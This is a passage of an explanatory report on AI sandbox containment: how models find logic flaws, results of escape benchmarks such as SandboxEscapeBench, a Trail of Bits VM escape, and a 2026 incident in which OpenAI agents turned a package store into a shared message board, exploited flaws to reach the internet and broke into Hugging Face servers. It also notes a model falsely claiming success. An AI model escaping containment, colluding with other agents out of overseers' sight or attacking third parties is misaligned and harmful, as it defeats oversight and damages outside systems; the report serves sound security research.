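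Garfinkel also warned about indirect routes to a resource. A tool may block a program from opening a connection but still let another service open one on the program's behalf. Vercel's filter had this general kind of flaw, and a package store carries the same kind of risk. Builders need to list everything that can reach the protected resource, as well as everything the program can reach directly.

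Even a correct refusal by a sandboxing tool can cause trouble if the program isn't written to handle it. For example, a program may ask the kernel to remove its special privileges before it processes untrusted data. If the tool refuses the request and the program doesn't check for the failure, it will process the data with its privileges intact. Builders should test what happens after a refusal, and stopping the program may be safer than letting it continue.

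These lessons also apply to monitors that review an AI agent's commands. What a command does depends on the files and programs already on the machine as well as on the command's text. A monitor can assess commands more accurately if it also records their effects, such as the files opened and the connections made, and keeps that record where the agent can't change it.

### What the counts miss

Any count of logic flaws includes only those that somebody has found. *Keel* (2026) studies an extension to the eBPF verifier that lets the kernel accept a program the verifier alone would reject, provided that the program comes with a mathematical proof of safety. A small checker in the kernel examines the proof. *Keel* reports 13 bugs in this checker, found unexpectedly during work to describe such checkers formally. The bugs were previously unknown, so earlier counts would have missed them. Some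 of them could cause the kernel to accept an unsafe program.

Public databases are especially incomplete. Only about 12% of the flaws collected by Chen and colleagues came from published vulnerability records or from syzbot, a service that continuously fuzzes the kernel. The rest came from the repair records, which are public for Linux but not for a company's in-house sandbox.

Bug lists that rely on fuzzing probably make logic flaws look rarer than they are, because they underrepresent the flaws that fuzzers don't detect. Chen and colleagues ran Syzkaller, the fuzzer behind syzbot, on one version of Linux for 72 hours. It executed about 140 million test programs and reached 47% of the verifier's main file, but the flaws it found were concentrated in a few kinds of runtime failure. The researchers also assessed two fuzzers designed for eBPF and judged that neither covered any category of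 verifier flaw effectively.

Fuzzing before release has the opposite effect. It removes mostly memory-safety flaws, so logic flaws make up a higher share of those published later. Nobody has measured which bias is larger.

It can also be unclear whether a flaw is in the sandbox at all. *Heimdall* (2026), which presents a tool for translating eBPF programs into Rust, lists nine kinds of faulty program that the verifier accepts. One real program leaked about 4 kilobytes of neighbouring kernel memory each time it handled a filename. The verifier could check that the copied data would fit in its destination, but not where the filename ended. The program's developer made the mistake, so it would not normally count as a flaw in the verifier, even though the verifier did not prevent the leak.

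There appears to be no public count of flaws of any kind in monitors of AI agents. Outsiders would find it hard to produce one because they would need the monitor's code or a record of what it missed. Even the company running the monitor may not have such a record, since a harmful action that the monitor wrongly approved looks the same in its log as a harmless one.

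## Can models find flaws that earlier testing missed?

AI models can find flaws that earlier testing missed, at least in software whose source code they can read. In 2026, they found flaws that had survived 15 years or more of fuzzing and human review. Most published examples are memory-safety flaws, partly because researchers can confirm those automatically. There is less public evidence on logic flaws, but it includes login systems that let people in without a password and a gap in a sandbox inside the Firefox browser.

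### How an AI code audit works

In April 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave selected organisations early access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview so that they could secure their software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how Anthropic's own researchers used it to audit code:

1. The model rates every file in a program from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that handles logins might get a 5.
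2. The researchers start many copies of the model, each in a container with the source code and a working copy of the program. Each copy gets a short request to find a vulnerability and a different file to focus on.
3. The agent reads the code and forms a hypothesis about what could go wrong.
4. It runs the program to test the hypothesis, adding debugging code if necessary. If the hypothesis fails, it goes back to step 3.
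5. It reports either that it found nothing or that it found a flaw, with an input that demonstrates the flaw and instructions for reproducing it.
6. A fresh agent receives the report and checks whether the flaw is real and important.

People then check the most serious reports before Anthropic sends them to the software's maintainers.

A fuzzer has no equivalent of step 3. In GitHub's division-by-zero example, the fuzzer never tried the one number that triggers the error, but an agent can work out that number by reading the line. An agent can also guess what a function is for from its name, comments and surrounding code. This ability is more useful for finding logic flaws, because it gives the agent a rough specification even if nobody has written one.

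Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a more elaborate procedure that the internet infrastructure company used on more than fifty of its own code repositories. One agent first maps the code, including the points where untrusted data enters. About fifty agents then search at the same time, each for one class of attack in one part of the code. A separate agent, which can't report findings of its own, tries to disprove each result. Another works out whether an attacker's input could reach the flaw from outside. Cloudflare had first pointed a single coding agent at a whole repository, but in a project of a hundred thousand lines, one session usefully covered perhaps 0.1% of the code before the agent ran out of working memory.

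### The Firefox audit

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* gives the most detailed public results. The model found 271 of the security bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. An attacker could trigger a high-severity bug when the victim browses normally, such as by visiting a web page, but a moderate one only if the victim takes unusual steps.

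Mozilla gives a bug a high rating if it shows certain symptoms of a memory error. It assumes that somebody could exploit the bug with enough effort, and generally doesn't build an attack to check. Real attackers usually need to combine several bugs to get through Firefox's layers of protection, so these ratings don't mean that 180 bugs could each have let an attacker take over a computer.

Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025, and 423 in April 2026. Apart from the 271, outsiders had reported 41 and Mozilla had found the other 111 itself, roughly a third of them through fuzzing and other methods that didn't use the AI pipeline. This comparison somewhat understates what fuzzing can find, because fuzzers had been running on Firefox for years and had already found many of the bugs within their reach. It is still fair evidence of what they had missed. One of the new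 bugs was in code that both Mozilla and outside researchers had fuzzed extensively, and two others were 15 and 20 years old.

Mozilla published short descriptions of twelve of the bugs it had recently fixed. They can be sorted like this:

| Kind of flaw | Number | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Logic flaw | 2 | A check on values leaving an internal sandbox had a gap; a privileged process agreed to decode images from an untrusted one |
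| Faulty check or assumption that leads to a memory error | 3 | A compiler made a wrong comparison; the browser could mistake a number for a pointer; a limit on table size missed a special case |
| Memory-safety flaw | 7 | Mostly use of memory that the program had already released |

The sorting is approximate. For example, the description of the 15-year-old bug doesn't name its type, but the bug involves the code that reclaims unused memory. Mozilla also chose the examples somewhat arbitrarily, so the proportions may not hold for the other bugs.

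Both pure logic flaws were at the edge of a sandbox, in code that determines what to trust. The eBPF verifier, whose flaws were also mostly logic errors, has a similar function.

Firefox displays each website in a sandboxed process with few privileges and leaves sensitive tasks to a privileged parent process. When auditing this boundary, Mozilla assumed that an attacker already controlled the sandboxed process, which is close to the position an AI agent starts from. Mozilla let the model rewrite any Firefox code that runs in that process.

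Mozilla says that escapes from the sandboxed process are notoriously hard to find by fuzzing, and that AI analysis covers this boundary much more thoroughly. The examples suggest some reasons. Two depend on the timing of messages between processes. Recognising the image flaw requires knowing which process should trust which data, because decoding an image is normal behaviour and causes no crash. Decoding it in the parent process was a flaw because image decoders sometimes have flaws of their own, and an attacker who exploited one there would be outside the sandbox.

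The gap in the internal sandbox is the most relevant of the twelve to containment. Firefox uses RLBox to confine third-party libraries, so that a flaw in one doesn't endanger the rest of the browser. RLBox is supposed to make Firefox check any value from these libraries before using it. The model found a gap in the checking code that a compromised library could use to escape.

### Old flaws in other software

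Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on. Researchers have written papers on how to fuzz this kind of software. FFmpeg keeps a table recording which section of a video frame each block of pixels belongs to, and it marks empty places in the table with a number that means "no owner". A sufficiently unusual video could contain a section with that same number, causing FFmpeg to treat a nonexistent block as real and write outside its memory.

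This was a reasoning error that caused a memory error, so a sanitizer would have caught it if a fuzzer had ever supplied a video that triggered it. Ordinary videos have only a handful of sections per frame, and small random changes to them would almost never bring them close to the number needed. Carlini and colleagues don't consider the flaw critical and think it would be hard to exploit.

The audit of FFmpeg took several hundred runs, cost about $10,000 and found several other vulnerabilities. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

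Mythos Preview also found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, or hypervisor, that companies were using in production. It was written in a memory-safe language. Such languages normally prevent memory-safety flaws, but they let programmers turn off the protection for short stretches of code, and a hypervisor's programmers have to do this because it deals directly with the hardware. The flaw was in one of these stretches, and it let a hostile virtual machine write to the host's memory. An attacker could easily have used it to disrupt the host, but the model did not manage to turn it into a working exploit.

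Anthropic hired security contractors to check the model's reports before sending them out. In 89% of 198 reports, the contractors gave the same severity rating as the model, and in 98% they were within one level. The model therefore seems to judge the severity of a flaw about as well as specialists. These figures don't measure how many flaws it missed.

Outsiders could check little of this in April because Anthropic doesn't publish details of flaws that attackers could still use, and maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities. For some of the rest, Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic fingerprints of the reports, which will let readers confirm later that the reports existed at the time.

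### Why memory-safety flaws dominate the evidence

Carlini and colleagues give several reasons for concentrating on memory-safety flaws. Much critical software is written in languages that permit them, and the easy ones have already been found, so finding the rest is a good test of a model. The team also knew the subject well, and a sanitizer can confirm a memory error with almost no risk of a mistake. All 112 Firefox bugs that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found and Anthropic sent to Mozilla were real.

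Some academic work has the same bias by design. In *FuzzingBrain V2*, Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system in which several AI agents read code, list suspicious points and try to write an input that triggers each one, while fuzzers run alongside. The researchers count a flaw as a vulnerability only if an input reliably causes a crash that a sanitizer detects. That definition excludes the flaw in the file server that sends forbidden files whenever its database is busy.

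Within those limits, the system found 36 of 40 flaws from a 2025 competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The winning team had found 29, but Sheng and colleagues made the task easier by giving their system the right fuzzer and sanitizer for each flaw. The system also found new flaws in real projects. The paper's main text lists 41, of which maintainers had confirmed 26 and fixed 23, while the abstract gives 29, all confirmed and fixed.

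The system needed to test the running program to find most of the hardest flaws. Without the tools that showed agents what the program did as it ran, the system found 28 of the 40 flaws, including only one of the 12 hardest, compared with nine when it had the tools. Sheng and colleagues also report that it struggles when a flaw needs several inputs in sequence or depends on a hidden state of the program. Both conditions are common in containment code.

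The tests AI companies use to track their models are skewed in a similar way. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's capabilities and safety, lists ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym among its cyber evaluations. These mainly measure how serious a crash a model can cause or whether it can take control of a program. A model could do very well on all four and still be poor at noticing a missing permission check.

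### Logic flaws that models have found

Carlini and colleagues describe logic flaws as gaps between what code does and what its specification or security model requires. They say Mythos Preview can reliably distinguish what code does from what it should do. For example, it can identify that a login function should admit only authorised users, even if the code lets others in.

They report logic flaws in three areas:

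- In web applications, the model found a large number, including several that let a stranger become an administrator and others that let someone log in without the password or the second authentication code.
- In popular cryptography libraries, it found mistakes that would allow an attacker to forge certificates or decrypt private communications. The maintainers of one library disclosed a critical flaw of this kind on the day the post appeared.
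- In the Linux kernel, it found that the kernel deliberately revealed one of its own memory addresses to ordinary programs. This undermined a defence that works by keeping such addresses secret.

Carlini and colleagues don't report a total number of logic flaws or an error rate. None of these examples comes from the software that starts containers or filters a sandbox's network traffic, but login systems are a reasonable stand-in because they also decide who may do what.

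Anthropic has also tested its models on smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, describes a set of 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. The model receives a contract's code and must find and exploit a flaw in a simulation. Mythos Preview succeeded on every vulnerability tested. Smart contracts seldom have memory-safety flaws, so most of these were probably logic flaws, such as letting the wrong person withdraw money. But the attacks were public, and the model's training data may have included descriptions of some of them.

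### Confirming a suspected logic flaw

Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their near-perfect check for memory errors doesn't work for logic errors. To confirm a logic error, an auditor has to show both that the program breaks a rule and that it was supposed to follow that rule.

The first part is often straightforward. Suppose an agent audits the same file server and suspects a flaw in its permission check. The agent can write a test with a fake database that never responds, request a file it isn't allowed to read, and check whether the server sends it. Anyone can repeat the test and get the same result.

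The second part may need a person, because only the team that runs the server can say for certain that the files are confidential. The kernel's leaked address is a harder case, because a programmer meant the kernel to reveal it. Calling this a flaw means deciding that keeping addresses secret matters more than whatever purpose the programmer had.

Logic flaws should be easier to confirm in sandboxes than in most software, because a sandbox's main rules are simple and rarely disputed. An operator can put a secret string in a file outside the sandbox and treat its appearance inside as proof of a flaw. ExploitGym already uses a secret string to check whether an attack has worked, according to Epoch AI. In smart contracts, the proof is that money has moved. With a test like this, an agent can check its own hypotheses about logic flaws almost as reliably as a sanitizer checks memory errors.

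This doesn't help with a monitor's verdicts, since somebody still has to judge whether an approved command was harmful.

### False alarms

Models report many flaws that don't exist. Cloudflare found that a model asked to look for bugs will report some whether or not the code has any, and that it hedges most of them with words like "possibly". Each false report takes time to dismiss. Mozilla tried audits with older models such as GPT-4 but gave up on using them widely because of the false alarms.

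Testing separated real bugs from mere suspicions. The system built by Sheng and colleagues raised 1,030 distinct suspicions in the 40 challenges, and a checking agent forwarded only 96. The last filter was whether the program crashed. A logic audit without a good test of its own would lack that filter, so its results could look more like the 1,030 suspicions than the 112 genuine Firefox bugs.

Cloudflare, however, found that its models raised more false alarms in projects written in languages that allow memory-safety flaws than in projects written in memory-safe languages, where a larger share of the possible flaws are logic flaws. This may only be because the memory-safe projects gave the models fewer possible flaws to flag. Cloudflare also says that its second agent, which tries to disprove findings, catches a good deal of noise that the first agent would miss when checking its own work.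 This kind of review doesn't need a sanitizer, so it could help with logic flaws too.

People still do much of the checking. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that early users had to direct the models and validate their output.

### How strong is the research?

Studies in this area warrant caution. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed all 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. They looked for nine pitfalls, such as testing a model on examples it might have seen in training, or cutting off code that was too long for the model to read. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls they contained. Papers on finding or repairing vulnerabilities had the highest rates of pitfalls.

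The effects can be large. In one of their experiments, adding a fifth of the test examples to the training data raised a model's score by about 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The 2026 audits avoid some of these problems. A model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about, and an input that crashes the program is good evidence whatever the model saw in training. But Evertz and colleagues warn that one name can refer to several versions of a model, and this happened with Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that some evaluators had tested an early version much weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners, which led people to conclude that the model was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

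Epoch AI is mainly unsure whether Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. It was clearly better at exploiting them, about seven months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI had no good benchmark for finding flaws, so it looked at public records. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, so the rise might have come from spending more on the search.

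The best evidence for this view comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data and one of the most heavily audited in the world. Its maintainers had already run several AI tools on it when Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this to mean that earlier models had already found nearly everything Mythos Preview could find. Cloudflare likewise reports that other models found a fair number of the same bugs in its code but often stopped before showing that anyone could exploit them.

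If Epoch AI is right, crediting one model with the discoveries was a mistake, but AI models as a group still found flaws that fuzzers and people had missed. Spending is harder to rule out as an explanation, because none of the companies spent the same amount on human auditors or more fuzzing for comparison. More fuzzing would probably have found few extra flaws for the money, given the diminishing returns that Böhme and Falk measured. Human experts might have done better, but there aren't enough of them to read every file in every important program.

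### Results from newer models

Models have continued to improve since then. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a model trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities. The model found 81 previously unknown high-severity vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber, New AI Model Designed To Detect Software Vulnerabilities*. Mozilla had been fixing bugs from AI audits since February, so unless most of the 81 were in new code, those audits had missed many vulnerabilities. A single audit that finds nothing therefore doesn't show that a sandbox has no flaws.

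Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in the same month and reported that it was better at finding vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). Access to the Mythos models is restricted, but teams can audit their own code without them. SecurityWeek reports that Claude Opus 5, a cheaper model from July, finds flaws at nearly the same rate as Mythos 5 but is much worse at exploiting them. Anthropic lets all Opus 5 users search source code for vulnerabilities, so a small evaluation team could use the model to check a network filter or file server the team wrote.

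An agent inside a sandbox has a harder task than an auditor, who has the source code, a working copy to experiment on, perhaps a thousand attempts, and the freedom to crash the program. The agent may have none of these. However, much containment code is open source, so the agent may know it from training or be able to download it. Keeping source code secret helps only partly, because Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview could reconstruct plausible source code from compiled programs and then find vulnerabilities in those programs, including commercial browsers and operating systems.

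## What do controlled tests of sandbox escape show?

Several teams have put models inside sandboxes and told them to escape. The best models of late 2025 nearly always escaped from badly configured containers, but could rarely exploit a flaw in the software itself. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could solve every task in the main public test at least once in five attempts. In August, an OpenAI model escaped from an updated virtual machine, partly by using flaws that nobody had reported. No one appears to have publicly measured how often a model can find an unknown logic flaw in a well-configured sandbox.

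### How SandboxEscapeBench works

The main test is SandboxEscapeBench, which Marchand and colleagues from the University of Oxford and UK AISI presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. In each of its 18 tasks, the model gets a command line in a container with a deliberate weakness. The model has to read a file outside the container and submit the secret string in it.

The container runs inside a virtual machine that holds the file, so a model that escapes the container still hasn't reached a physical computer.

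Four tasks involve weaknesses in orchestration, the software that manages containers across many machines. Eight involve weaknesses in the container runtime, and six in the kernel. All the weaknesses were publicly known, and the software flaws among them date from 2016 to 2024.

A security expert graded the tasks from 1 to 5 by how hard they would be for a human specialist. A grade 1 task should take less than ten minutes and a grade 5 task one to two hours. Two other experts graded the tasks independently, and the three never differed by more than two grades on any task.

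Each model made five attempts at each task. In the first round, an attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Each model was told that it was helping a security company with authorised testing and should look for vulnerabilities in the runtime, configuration or kernel. The test measures whether models can escape, not whether they would try without being asked.

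The secret string was a necessary precaution because DeepSeek-R1 wrongly claimed success in 87% of its failed attempts and submitted an average of 21 wrong strings per attempt.

### Results

Marchand and colleagues first tested nine models, of which GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did best. Soon after releasing the benchmark, they tested newer models with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded:

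| Grade | Tasks | GPT-5 | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 100% | 100% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 7 | 41% | 41% | 66% | 69% | 86% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 5 | 3 | 0% | 14% | 47% | 33% | 87% |
| All | 18 | 49% | 52% | 64% | 66% | 84% |

The paper also gives an overall figure of 56% for Opus 4.5. It describes this as a share of attempts, but the number matches the share of tasks that Opus 4.5 solved at least once (10 out of 18). That share is the right figure to compare with Mythos Preview's 100%, which also counts tasks solved at least once. Counting the attempts missing from the table as failures gives a figure of 49% for Opus 4.5.

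The 14% success rate on grade 5 is doubtful. It comes from two successes on a single task. Opus 4.5 also found an easier, unintended way to solve that task, so the two successes may not show that it could use the planted flaw. UK AISI's summary of the first results, *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, says that no model solved the hardest scenarios.

Part of the improvement between the two rounds must be due to the budget, which was 40 times larger in the second. Comparing models within the second round avoids this problem, and Mythos Preview still did much better than Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5.

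Some of the low scores reflect refusals or early stopping. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27% of attempts, far fewer than the older GPT-5. In 92% of its failures, it stopped before its budget ran out, often with a message that it needed authorisation to continue. Its score is therefore a poor measure of what it could do if it continued.

### Misconfigurations and logic flaws

The grades hide a difference that matters more for logic flaws. Marchand and colleagues describe each weakness, so the tasks can be sorted by kind of fault:

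| Kind of weakness | Tasks | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconfiguration | 8 | 38 of 38 | 36 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Logic flaw | 7 | 2 of 31 | 16 of 35 | 14 of 35 | 26 of 35 |
| Other software flaw | 3 | 4 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

The misconfigurations mostly give a container more privileges than it needs or expose part of the host to it. The logic flaws include a missing permission check, a wrong inference by the eBPF verifier, and runtimes that leave a host component accessible to the container. The other three flaws involve memory errors or the timing of parallel tasks. Some of these classifications are debatable because a logic flaw can lead to a memory error.

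Opus 4.5 escaped every time when the container was misconfigured, but almost never when it had to exploit a logic flaw. The logic flaws were graded as more difficult on average, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. At difficulty grade 3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 together succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts on misconfigurations and in none of 28 on logic flaws. A few months later, Mythos Preview succeeded in about three quarters of its attempts on logic flaws.

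These were known flaws, so the models mainly had to recognise one and use it. That is easier than finding a new flaw, but it still requires understanding how a rule has failed and what the failure allows.

The two grade 4 tasks, both on logic flaws, were the hardest for models. Only Mythos Preview solved either of them, and it succeeded in just three of ten attempts, compared with 13 of 15 on the supposedly harder grade 5. Both tasks depend on a program outside the container that the agent can't inspect directly. Models may have struggled because they are worse at reasoning about software they can't read or run. If so, supporting services such as package stores would be harder targets than the kernel. But this evidence comes from only two tasks, and some of the failures had another cause.

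### Crashes

In the longer runs, models often crashed the sandbox while trying to escape it. An attempted exploit made the container or the whole virtual machine stop responding, so the agent could do nothing more. This happened in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts, 20 of Opus 4.6's 31 and 15 of GPT-5.5's 32. About three quarters of the crashes affected only the container or the software managing it, and the rest took down the virtual machine.

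Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because, in real use, it would attract attention and end the agent's run. This is reasonable for estimating the chance of a quiet escape, but it means that Mythos Preview's 84% success rate understates how often the model had found a promising line of attack. Operators therefore have a reason to investigate a crashed sandbox before restarting it, since the crash may have come from such an attack.

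### More computation

In the first round, success rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the token budget. If p is the share of attempts that succeed and T is the number of tokens allowed, then

p ≈ a + b × log₁₀(T)

where a and b are constants for a given model and set of tasks. Every tenfold increase in the budget adds the same amount, b, to the success rate. For example, suppose that a model succeeds 30% of the time with 100,000 tokens and that b is 20 percentage points. It would then succeed about 50% of the time with a million tokens and 70% with ten million. The gains get steadily more expensive, but there is no budget at which an evaluator can say that the model has shown everything it can do.

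This is an average over many tasks, and success on a single task can jump. A model may fail every time at 100,000 tokens because the attack takes more steps than that budget allows. Marchand and colleagues therefore warn that a lack of successes at one budget doesn't prove that a model can't use a flaw.

The newer models followed the same pattern on easy tasks until they reached 100%. On harder tasks their success rates levelled off largely because of the crashes, so it isn't clear that they had reached their limit.

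An evaluator can also use tokens for more attempts instead of longer ones. On some tasks, the successful attempts all used a similar number of tokens, which suggests that an attempt needs a minimum length to work. On others, the number varied widely and success depended more on luck, so several short attempts might do better than one long one. A company that runs thousands of agents should consider the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If a model succeeds in 20% of attempts and the attempts are independent, that chance is 67% over five attempts.

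### Finding a flaw and using it

Marchand and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 hints that named the flaw or its type, to separate the skill of finding a flaw from the skill of using it. A model that succeeds only with the hint had trouble finding the flaw, while one that fails even with the hint probably had trouble using the flaw.

Hints helped both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 a great deal when they had fewer than 100,000 tokens, so the models had been spending much of their early effort on finding the weakness. With larger budgets, hints roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks and let it succeed with far fewer tokens, but they hardly changed GPT-5's results. The researchers suggest that GPT-5 learns useful things about its surroundings when it explores unaided, and that a hint may cut this exploration short.

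At least for Opus 4.5, the results without hints understate the risk from publicly described flaws, because an agent with web access could look up a description and use it as a hint. SandboxEscapeBench's agents had no web search tool, and the researchers expect better-equipped agents to do better.

### Four unintended routes

While developing the benchmark, the researchers found four unplanned ways to reach the file. In two, a model logged in to the virtual machine with well-known default credentials that the machine's build software had left in place. In the other two, a model ignored the planted kernel flaw and used an easier one in the same outdated kernel.

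The team closed all four routes. The default credentials were a misconfiguration that nobody noticed until a model used them, even though specialists in containment had built the test. A list of known weaknesses is therefore a poor way to predict where an agent will get out, because an agent trying to get the file can use any weakness it finds, including one in the test equipment.

### Limits of the benchmark

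Every task contains a weakness, and the instructions include where to look for it, so the success rates don't measure how often real sandboxes have weaknesses. A model that scores 100% might still fail to escape a container without a known flaw.

Models have probably seen many of these flaws in training, since descriptions of them have been public for years. In one of the unintended routes, the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized where to find the default credentials. UK AISI keeps a private set of tasks for its own evaluations, which should help with this problem, but the published scores come from the public set.

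The benchmark also covers only part of containment. Thirteen of the 18 tasks concern configuration or flaws in the kernel, and none involves a package store, the kind of program that failed in OpenAI's incident. No task involved finding flaws in a monitor. There was also little monitoring during the attempts, so a model could try methods that might have set off an alarm under closer monitoring.

Other tests fill some of these gaps. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists only six papers in its category for escape tests and similar benchmarks. According to the survey, one of them, SandboxEval, tests the sandbox rather than the model by checking whether untrusted code run in an evaluation framework can leak data, change files or reach the network. *ExploitGym* tests whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks, with standard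 defences switched on and then off. Switching a sandbox's layers on and off in escape tasks would show how much protection each one adds.

### Escapes that didn't rely on planted flaws

Anthropic tested an early version of Mythos Preview by having a simulated user tell it to escape from a sandbox, according to Futurism. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports that the model developed an exploit and used it to reach the internet. The researcher in charge learned of this from an unexpected message. In SandboxEscapeBench, models try to get from a container to its host, whereas this model got past limits on its network access.

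The most detailed test against ordinary, unweakened software is in Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026). A researcher at this security company told OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to break out of a virtual machine on a Linux computer and read a file on the host. The researcher made the target harder after each round:

| Target | What the agent used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The computer as it was | A kernel flaw disclosed a few weeks earlier | The host froze |
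| The same computer with its kernel updated | A disclosed flaw and a bug that nobody had labelled a security problem, both in a networking library | Escape |
| The virtual machine software rebuilt from the latest source code | Three zero-days and one flaw with a fix that hadn't reached the computer | Escape |
| Firecracker, a hypervisor with fewer features to attack | Kernel flaws that the developers had already fixed | The host froze, but no escape |

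Trail of Bits counts the first round as an escape because the agent had built its own exploit and would probably have got it working. On a stricter count, there were two escapes.

Of these tests, the third round comes closest to answering the question. The agent worked for about twelve hours, gave up on several approaches and then studied the source code of the kernel and the virtual machine software. Three of the four flaws it combined began as logic errors. One was a missing check, and in the other two the host relied on an out-of-date record of the virtual machine's memory. Garfinkel warned in 2003 about this kind of mismatch in monitors. The fourth was an ordinary memory-safety flaw. So a model can find unknown logic errors in containment code and use them to escape, although the errors in this case led to memory errors and weren't simply wrong permissions.

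This was one researcher's experiment on one computer, so it gives no success rate. The setup also made the task easier in some ways. The agent started outside the virtual machine and logged in to it, which let it continue after a crash and may have helped it learn about the host. The researcher also restarted the computer whenever it froze, while a real operator might have ended the run at the first freeze.

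OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, went further against a different target, a hardened web browser. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that in tests by experts, the model found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack. When the browser opened a file, the attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. OpenAI doesn't say whether any of the flaws were logic flaws.

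One way to deal with models' memory of old flaws is to test them on recent ones. In the same tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen those flaws in training, so it built a second version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. The model did well on those too, and while doing so it discovered and used two flaws that weren't part of the test.

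UK AISI removed all planted flaws from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both models broke into the network in every completed run, with their safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous generation, never broke in. Breaking into a network isn't the same as escaping a sandbox, but both require finding a route that nobody put there on purpose. Because the gap between generations is so large, GPT-5.6-Cyber's failure to escape from Firecracker in August is weak evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra would fail too.

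## What happened when containment failed in 2026?

In 2026, models from four companies reached parts of the internet that their testers had meant to close off. In OpenAI's own sandbox, agents got out by finding flaws that the software's maker didn't know about, most of them logic flaws. In the other cases, somebody had left a connection open, so the models didn't need to find a flaw.

### How the package store became the way out

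OpenAI ran a copy of Artifactory, a JFrog product, as the package store for its agents. The store could reach the internet, but the agents' containers had no direct internet access. Many runs logged in to the store with the same credential.

The trouble started during training on 8 May, when OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, completing a spreadsheet using documents it couldn't open. The agent tried to get the store to fetch them and failed. Four days later, an agent that was missing a file left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and left their own, and the store became a message board for agents that were supposed to be working separately. On 26 May, partly using information from the board, agents got the store to send requests to the internet for them.

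The shared credential let agents write to the store, so the message board itself didn't depend on a flaw. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), done with the nonprofit Redwood Research, reports that the store isn't explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate. OpenAI was relying on the store for a kind of isolation it didn't offer.

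On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator access to the store through a logic flaw. A service renewed a credential without properly verifying the claim the credential was based on. The agents could then run their own commands inside the store.

Late on 4 July, the store stopped working under the load of the agents' traffic. The next day, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that somebody had taken control. Over 5 and 6 July, OpenAI rebuilt the store, stopped giving new runs the shared credential, blocked the part with the credential flaw and restricted the requests agents could make. It also reported the flaw to JFrog. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

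The repairs held for about two days. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed on 6 July, but just after midnight on 8 July agents got through using a separate flaw, also previously unknown. OpenAI had fixed the flaw it had found but kept the design, which relied on one complicated program to reject every improper request from many persistent agents.

On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet directly. The network filter correctly blocked the connection, so the agent went through the store instead.

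Once online, agents stuck on their tasks looked for ways to cheat and turned to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They used credentials exposed on the public internet and further flaws in Hugging Face's software. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR counts about 1,200 agents on the message board in this period, about 700 of which joined the attack.

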